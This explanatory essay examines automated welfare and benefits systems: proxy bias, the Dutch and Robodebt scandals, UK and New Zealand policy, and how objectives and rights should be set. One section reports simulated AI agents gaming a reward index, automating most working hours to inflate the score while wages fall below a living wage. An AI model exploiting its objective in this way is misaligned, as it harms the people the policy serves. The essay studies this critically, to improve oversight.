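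Suppose that each chronic illness costs $2,000 a year to treat for patients with good access to care and $1,200 for patients with poor access, and that the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,000. Patients with good access qualify with four illnesses, while those with poor access need six. More data or a better algorithm would not close this gap, because it remains even when the model predicts every patient's cost exactly, as its designers intended.

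Testing the model against actual costs would not reveal the problem either. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they later developed a fairer and more accurate version. It also notes that their findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Regulators later identified the product as Optum's Impact Pro, according to *The Optum Healthcare Algorithm Bias Against Black Patients (2019)*.

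Welfare ministries have many similar proxies. An employment service might train a model to predict who will stop claiming benefits, because its records show this reliably. People stop claiming when they find work, but also when they give up on the paperwork, move in with relatives or die. If the service chose whatever support ended the most claims, it could favour a more exhausting application process. A fraud model trained on past investigations has a related weakness, since it reflects where investigators found errors, which depends on where they looked.

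### Policies that satisfy only the formula

Even when the goal is roughly right, the software may score well in a way its designers did not foresee. For example, an optimiser might tax people on middle incomes to lower a relative poverty line. Researchers can use simulated economies to look for such policies before anyone has to live under them.

The best-known example is the AI Economist, which Zheng and colleagues described in 2022. In their simulation, workers gather materials, trade and build houses, while a planner sets income taxes. Both learn by trial and error. The workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low earnings. Even so, the planner achieved a better balance of equality and productivity than standard tax formulas did, because it learned while the workers were adapting. This learning takes thousands of simulated years, which a ministry cannot replicate with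 real citizens, so the usefulness of such results depends on how closely the simulated workers resemble real people.

Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, gives a clearer example of an index going wrong. The index is meant to help governments judge how much automation is good for people. It multiplies three scores, each of which starts at or near 1:

- Agency depends on employment, on how people can use the time that automation saves, and on whether wages reach a living wage.
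- Wellbeing depends on how many hours people have for family and rest.
- Economic stability depends mainly on income per person, inequality and employment.

Kandasamy simulated an economy with settings based on the United States, in which software agents represented government, industry and the population. The agents learned by trial and error, with the index as their reward. They usually ended up automating 25 to 40 hours of a 40-hour working week. Wellbeing rose to between 2.0 and 2.4 because people had so much free time, and agency fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 because wages dropped below the living wage. The index reached about 1.4 to 1.7, compared with only about 1.05 to 1.15 for another set of agents that aimed for the level of automation Kandasamy's equations recommend.

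Kandasamy multiplied the scores so that a high one could not make up for a low one, but multiplication only guarantees this when a score falls to zero. An economy that scores 0.7 on agency, 2.2 on wellbeing and 1 on stability has an index of 1.54, which is higher than that of an economy that scores 1 on all three.

The proposed remedy is a separate minimum for what Kandasamy calls redistribution, the share of the saved hours that people can spend on family and rest. This may not be enough. The minimum for these settings is about 42%, but under the wellbeing formula, a score of 2.4 is possible only if more than half of the saved hours go to family and rest. The agents could therefore have met the minimum and still left people without a living wage. A separate minimum for wages would address the problem directly.

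The simulation shows that a ministry should run an optimiser on its own formula before using it, and look closely at the policies that score best. If officials would be ashamed to defend the top-scoring policy in public, the formula needs a constraint. The simulation is not evidence of what automation will do to real wages, because its result follows from equations that one researcher chose.

### A monitoring routine

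These failures leave different signs, and some of them can appear while the official score is improving.

| What has gone wrong | Sign to look for | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants or officials alter records | Too many people just inside the cutoff, or many identical answers | The ministry's own records, then random audits |
| People change their lives to qualify | Fewer people near the cutoff take formal jobs | A comparison group |
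| The system predicts the wrong outcome | People with the same score differ in need | A direct measure of need, by group |
| The optimiser exploits the formula | The score rises while people are worse off in other ways | A second measure outside the objective |

Officials can check for bunching at almost no cost by counting the people within three points on each side of the cutoff each month. The two counts will rarely be equal, but a sudden change after the rule becomes public is a strong warning sign.

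The second measure should cover something that optimising the score could plausibly damage. A ministry that maximises life satisfaction might track how many people skip meals, and one that minimises the poverty gap might track school attendance. Either ministry should collect this information through an anonymous survey and never attach money to the results, or the second measure will become as unreliable as the first.

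Auditors should visit a random sample of both recipients and people the system refused. If they visit only the cases a model has flagged, they will never learn what the model misses. The sample can be fairly small. If 20 of 400 randomly chosen records turn out to be false, the true share is probably between 3% and 7%. The auditors should come from outside the office that entered the data, since in Colombia the people responsible for checking the forms may have taken part in the fraud. Camacho and Conover also found some evidence of less cheating in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers, so publishing local audit results may help.

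A comparison group shows whether a change is due to the rule or to something else, such as a recession. The ministry could introduce the new system in randomly chosen districts and keep the old one elsewhere for a year or two. It has to do this at the start, because once the system covers the whole country there is nobody left to compare with.

Finally, before the system starts, the ministry should set a date for revising the weights. Retraining more often is not necessarily better. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, a standard model that kept retraining on people's latest behaviour came close to the robust rule after about four rounds, but then got worse. When predicting intelligence, it eventually became less accurate than before any retraining. The ministry should therefore refit its model to a new survey in which people have nothing to gain from their answers. Weights that express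 values, such as η and α, also need a fixed date, because officials who can change them at any time can choose the numbers that make last year's results look best.

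## Deciding who sets the goal and what it may not override

A system that maximises welfare needs someone with the authority to set its weights, and a list of things it may not do no matter how much they would raise the score. Philosophers disagree about how long that list should be, and some doubt that a state should maximise welfare at all.

### Objections to maximising welfare

John Rawls argued in 1971 that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. A person can sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because they also get the benefit. A utilitarian state applies the same reasoning to a whole society, where the people who are made worse off may get nothing in return.

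Suppose a council could stop paying for a disabled man's carer, which would lower his life satisfaction from 4 to 1, and spend the money on a park that would raise 400 people's satisfaction from 8 to 8.01. The park users would gain 4 points in total and he would lose 3, so a plain sum favours the park. Giving priority to people with low wellbeing reverses the decision. With an α of 0.5, his loss counts for 2 and the park users' gain for 1.4. But if the park served 600 people, their gain would count for 2.1, and he would lose his carer. Enough park users would outweigh his loss at any α, though a higher α raises the number needed.

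Rawls's objection can't rule out every trade of this kind, since any budget leaves somebody worse off than another budget would. It is a more convincing reason to protect a few things from any trade, such as the help a person needs to get out of bed.

Amartya Sen objected that welfare numbers leave out facts that matter morally. In an example from 1979, the state taxes a rich person to help a poor one. Sen then imagined that the poor person instead tortures the rich one and enjoys it, and that each ends up with the same utility as under the tax. Anyone who judges by welfare alone and approves of the tax must also approve of the torture. This holds for the plain sum, the Nash product and worst-off first.

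A benefits ministry could face a milder version. Suppose two fraud models each suspend 1,000 honest claimants, one more or less at random and the other by picking people born abroad. If both lower total welfare by the same amount, a welfare objective ranks them equally, although only the second discriminates. Utilitarians reply that discrimination also causes fear and resentment, which lower welfare. That is often true, but the ministry would have to detect these effects in its data, and the reply gives no reason to object if the victims never find out that they were discriminated against.

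Bernard Williams was concerned about who does the maximising. He used the phrase "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, for an arrangement in which officials privately calculate what is best while everyone else follows simpler rules and never hears the real reasons. This lets the officials manage citizens without having to persuade them.

Benefits agencies have a legitimate reason to hide the facts a model uses, because people game the rules they know, as they did in the Nairobi experiment. That reason doesn't apply to the model's goal. A claimant who learns that a system minimises overpayments can object to that goal but can do little else with the knowledge.

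### Is utilitarianism better suited to officials?

In 1995 the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that utilitarianism suits public officials better than private individuals. A father should not be impartial between feeding his own children and someone else's, but an official who favoured her own children would be corrupt. Officials also know how people usually fare but little about any one citizen, and they have to act through general rules that apply to thousands of cases.

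Those rules need to be public and fairly stable, since people can't plan their lives around a rule they don't know or one that changes every week. Goodin thought this removed many of the most alarming examples. A sheriff might do some good by secretly framing one innocent man, but a standing public policy of framing innocent people would terrify everyone.

Some automated rules fit this argument well. A published proxy means test with ten questions is general and impartial, and a family can work out its own score. The argument is much weaker for a model that uses hundreds of facts, some confidential, and that engineers retrain every few months. Nobody could have planned around the phone model in Bangladesh. Goodin's defence therefore supports a utilitarian ministry only if the ministry gives up some accuracy for rules people can understand.

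It also doesn't help the man with the carer, because a general, public policy of moving money from intensive care packages to parks could still have the higher total.

### Writing rights into the formula

Suppose a ministry wants the allocation rule π that produces the most welfare, W(π), within its budget. It can add a right to this problem in three ways:

- A hard constraint removes some rules from the list. For example, the software may consider only rules that make no use of nationality.
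- A floor guarantees a minimum, so that y ≥ m for every person, where y is what the person has after the transfer and m is the minimum.
- A weighted term puts a price on violations. The software maximises W(π) − λ × V(π), where V(π) is the number of violations and λ is the amount of welfare that the ministry would give up to prevent one.

These behave very differently when the budget shrinks.

Whatever its budget, the ministry can obey a ban on using nationality, because it can always leave a fact out. Robert Nozick called such limits on what one may do to people "side constraints". A duty to do something is harder to keep because it can require money. If staff must read every reply before the software stops a payment, for example, the ministry has to pay for their time before it spends money on anything else.

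The budget may be too small to bring everyone up to the floor. Suppose 1,000 people each need £6,000 from the ministry to reach the minimum. With £8 million, the software pays for the floor and has £2 million left to maximise welfare. With £5 million, no rule can bring everyone up to the minimum, and the software returns an error. The error is useful if it forces ministers to find more money or openly lower the minimum. But a shortfall is dangerous if a programmer has told the software to come as close to the floor as it can. If "close" means leaving as few people as possible below the floor, the software will pay 833 people in full and leave 167 with little or nothing. Where needs differ, it will leave out the people who need most, just as a system that minimises the poverty rate does. The ministry should decide in advance what the software will do if the budget is too small.

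A weighted term always gives an answer, but it can stop protecting anyone even if the ministry's values have not changed. Suppose it costs £50 to have someone read a reply before a suspension, and the penalty λ is 0.01 WELLBYs for each suspension without that check. In a good year, the least effective programme the ministry funds produces one WELLBY for every £10,000. Taking £50 from it loses 0.005 WELLBYs, so the software funds the checks. After a budget cut, the least effective programme still funded produces one WELLBY for every £2,500. Taking £50 from it would lose 0.02 WELLBYs, so the software drops every check at once.

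A weighted term suits things that are a matter of degree, such as how long people wait for an appointment, but it is a poor way to protect anything people need most when money is short.

Some rights don't fit any of these forms exactly, because the system can't detect when it has violated them. The only way to guarantee that no eligible person is refused is to refuse nobody, and even the best method in Bangladesh missed about half of the poorest households. A ministry can, however, guarantee a quick review by a person with the power to pay.

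### The Dutch and Australian scandals

The two best-known failures of automation in benefits came from systems with aims other than welfare, poverty reduction or happiness. In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked claims later. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors and gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Parents who could not document part of their costs often had to repay a whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The data protection authority found that in 2018 the tax authority still held records of dual nationality for 1.4 million people. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents, and the government resigned the following month.

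*How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of families were wrongly accused of fraud, and describes the system as maximising the recovery of money with nothing to protect due process. That description fits the policy as a whole better than it fits the model, which only predicted errors. A more accurate model would have found more parents who had made small mistakes, and they would still have received ruinous bills.

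Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme took people's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as what they had earned each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then claimed benefits for six months with no earnings. Her average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have earned that much in every fortnight of her claim without reporting it. The government then asked people like her to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years before.

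When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". According to CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026), the government expected the scheme to save A$1.7 billion, but it has cost around A$2.4 billion.

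Neither system gave any weight to the welfare of the people it pursued, so neither scandal is evidence against maximising welfare. A welfare objective would have counted the harm of taking A$2,000 from someone with no savings. But a system with that objective would still have relied on the same incorrect income figures, and it could have permitted some false debts if the recovered money did enough good elsewhere. Constraints on evidence and procedure, such as a rule that the state must prove a debt before it collects one, would have protected people in both countries.

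### Britain's overpayment target

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wants to cut overpayments to 2.8% of benefit spending by 2028–29. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments in 2025–26 at 3.2%, or £9.9 billion. Officials' errors also left people underpaid by £1.2 billion. Claimants missed out on another £3.7 billion because they made mistakes or did not report a change, and the department leaves that sum out of its fraud and error statistics.

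The target counts only overpayments, so a model built to meet it would get no credit for finding a woman whose disability has worsened and who doesn't know she could claim more. In its February 2026 report, *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, the Public Accounts Committee noted that work on the causes of error had concentrated on claimants' mistakes and neglected those made by officials.

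The model now being trialled selects Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, compared with the 24% the department had expected. About four in five of the people reviewed were therefore receiving the right amount, as far as the reviewers could tell.

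A better model could spare many people with correct claims from review. Suppose it raised the share of reviews that find an error from 20% to 40%. The department could then find 1,000 errors with 2,500 reviews instead of 5,000, and would review 1,500 correct claims instead of 4,000. Or it could keep doing 5,000 reviews, which would find 2,000 errors and include 3,000 correct claims. A department that counted the stress of a review would probably do fewer reviews, but one that counts only overpayments has no reason to stop while another review recovers more than it costs.

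Nobody has measured that stress well. The first empirical study of the reviews, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), draws on interviews with 22 people. Millions of claimants will go through the reviews in the coming years.

The department's older model, which scores requests for advance payments, gives some idea of what to expect. The Department for Work and Pensions told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that it flagged and staff then rejected. The department paid out £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25 alone. It credits its wider controls with preventing much more fraud. According to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*, the department's own analysis found that the model disproportionately referred older people and non-UK nationals for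 review. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter in August 2026 without further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

IBTimes UK reports that the department says some of the new model's criteria must stay confidential. Keeping individual warning signs secret is reasonable, but it would be much harder to justify concealing how the model weighs a missed overpayment against a needless review.

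The same techniques can also help claimants. Another of the department's models identifies child maintenance arrangements that are likely to break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that this keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*.

### New Zealand's new law

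New Zealand's Parliament passed its bill on automated benefit decisions under urgency in late May 2026, with no select committee or public submissions, and the bill received royal assent on 4 June (New Zealand Parliament, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, 2026). Most of it took effect on 1 July.

In the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the minister said that automation would handle straightforward decisions that need no discretion. The government's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* is much broader, letting the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system "to make any decision, exercise any power" under the legislation it administers. The ministry must, however, maintain a standard that covers seven topics, including accuracy, bias, transparency and human oversight, and must consult the Privacy Commissioner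 and the Human Rights Commission when it changes that standard.

The standard, published in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), treats efficiency as the goal and claimants' interests mostly as constraints. Automation must make decisions more efficient and effective. It must not put extra burdens on the people affected, and the ministry must check, as far as possible, that it will not deny them what they are entitled to. Officials can relax some of these constraints, since the chief executive can approve exceptions to the standard and the manager responsible for a system can accept any remaining bias. Contrary to the minister's assurance, the standard also allows discretionary decisions to be automated once a manager has dealt with the legal risks or accepted them.

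CCS Disability Action, a charity, argues that a system designed to pay out less will tend to refuse people. It says the government expects the change to reduce benefit payments by $55 million over four years, though it links most of that figure to cuts in a different payment. The Ministry of Social Development's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026) estimates that a wider package of measures will save $158 million over five years. Only about $20.5 million of that comes from this law, through new checks when a claimant's child turns 18. The claim that automation will reduce benefits therefore has less support than the charity suggests, though the same statement says the ministry will suspend people who do not reply to its requests. It also says that the ministry did not specifically consult Māori, who are overrepresented among claimants, and that the Privacy Commissioner's office remained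 worried that the power was so general.

Suspensions had already gone wrong under a 2025 law that requires yearly checks on about 330,000 people. The Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) reports that the ministry expected a third of those who replied to have a change to declare, but about 80% did, and staff fell behind. Some people lost payments even though they had done everything asked of them. They included 2,460 people on a main benefit, who were later owed $390 on average, and 11,990 who received supplementary help. Another 16,270 pensioners and veterans had winter energy payments affected because the law lacked a clause to protect them. The ministry apologised and repaid the money.

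The problem came from a rule that stopped payments at a deadline and a shortage of people to read the replies, not from errors in a model's assessments. If the default had been to keep paying until someone had read the reply, the ministry would have made some overpayments because of the backlog, but claimants would not have lost any money.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025) gives contractual necessity and explicit consent as examples of the exceptions. Benefits agencies will more often rely on another, which allows such decisions where a law authorises them and protects people's rights. Adding a member of staff at the end doesn't always exempt an agency from the rule, because the EU's highest court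 held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in 2025, but people can still contest a decision and ask for a human to intervene.

The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Its requirements for these systems include testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using one, and people affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it. The original Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 and gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into line. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the August 2026 date to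 December 2027 at the latest.

The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's division by 26 would probably have fallen outside that definition, as might much of what New Zealand is automating. CCS Disability Action compares New Zealand's law unfavourably with the EU's, but a claimant in Europe challenging a decision made by simple rules would have to rely mainly on data protection law and ordinary administrative law.

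These duties concern how a system works far more than what it is for. Common fairness tests have the same limit. Predictive parity, for example, compares how often a system's selections are correct in different groups. For a fraud model, it would require reviews of flagged cases to find errors equally often among citizens and foreigners. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, points out that a system with perfect predictions passes automatically, however unequal its effects on people's lives. With a perfect model, the Dutch tax authority could have passed this test and still kept demanding repayment of a year's benefit because of a missing receipt.

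Courts occasionally stop governments from using an automated system. In 2020 a court in The Hague barred the Dutch government from using SyRI, which combined data from many agencies to look for likely benefit fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the system was too opaque to justify the intrusion into people's private lives.

### Who should choose the objective

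Elected ministers are the obvious people to set the goal, since voters can remove them. But an objective is easy to bury in a contract or technical annex, where few voters will see it. Ministers also have budgets to meet, which may be why their published targets are so often about money.

Experts are better placed to estimate η, but they have no special authority over α, which is a moral choice. The British review of discount rates worked reasonably well because experts recommended values and gave their reasons, and ministers decided which recommendations to accept.

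Surveys can reach people whom neither group listens to, but they are an unreliable basis for a precise weight. Two British surveys implied values of α that differed by a factor of four or more. A citizens' assembly partly addresses this problem by giving people time. Ireland brought together 99 citizens, chosen to reflect the population, who spent several weekends on the country's abortion law before a referendum changed it in 2018. An assembly on benefits could hear from claimants, see who gains and loses under each value of α, and ask questions until its members understood the choice. But if a tenth of the population claims a benefit, a representative assembly of 99 would include only about ten claimants, so the organisers might need to invite more.

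Kasy argues for something more ambitious. AI systems maximise a single objective in a society where people want different things, so nearly every system creates winners and losers. For a small change in policy, Kasy writes the effect on social welfare as

dF = Σ ω × dV,

where dV is the change in one person's welfare and ω is that person's welfare weight. Somebody always sets the ω, if only by default. Weights can be read back from existing policy, as in the PROGRESA study, and Kasy suggests treating them as a measure of who has power in a society. The remedy Kasy proposes is democratic control of the objectives, and also of the data and computing power behind them, which Kasy calls the means of prediction. National elections would not be enough, because the people whom a system affects most should have a say in it at other levels too.

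Part of this argument concerns companies, which Kasy thinks can't be trusted to put social welfare ahead of profit. A ministry has no shareholders, but one that judges itself by the overpayments it recovers has a similarly narrow interest. Kasy's other reason, that people have a right to shape the rules they live under, applies fully to ministries. The argument leaves open who counts as affected. A benefits system affects claimants most, but taxpayers fund it, and a vote among claimants alone would not settle what the two groups owe each other.

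People may also fail to agree on a complete formula. Korinek and Balwit expect that a society can rank only some outcomes, and that in practice its AI systems will have to work from this partial ranking. A ministry could, for example, automate the cases where all the plausible weights give the same answer and send the rest to staff. The system would decide fewer cases, but it would preserve some of the room for compromise that Diane Coyle fears code will remove.

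Parliament could sensibly set the goal and the constraints in law, while experts supply the estimates and an assembly that includes claimants advises on the weights. New Zealand's parliament did almost the opposite when it hastily passed a general power and left the ministry to decide how to use it.

### What a ministry should publish

New Zealand's standard is a good model for contesting a decision. The ministry must tell each person the outcome, who is accountable for it and how to appeal. A human must hear the appeal and have the power to correct the decision and to look beyond the part the software handled. The ministry also has to announce some of its automated systems. A July notice in the New Zealand Gazette gives one system's purpose as reducing the burden on staff and maximising efficiencies, which is at least a stated goal that citizens can dispute.

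To let people contest the goal as well as the decision, a ministry should publish:

- the objective, in plain words and as a formula, including whose welfare it counts and which effects it leaves out
- who chose it, under what law, and when they will next review it
- every weight that expresses a value, such as η, α, the poverty line or the price of a wrongful suspension, with examples of who would gain and lose if it changed
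- the constraints, who can waive them, and what the system does when the budget cannot meet them all
- the kinds of data it uses, and the reason for keeping any of them secret
- its errors in both directions, including underpayments, missed claims and needless reviews, broken down by group
- for each person, the decision, the facts behind it and how to reach someone who can change it
- how to challenge the objective itself, and which public body has to answer
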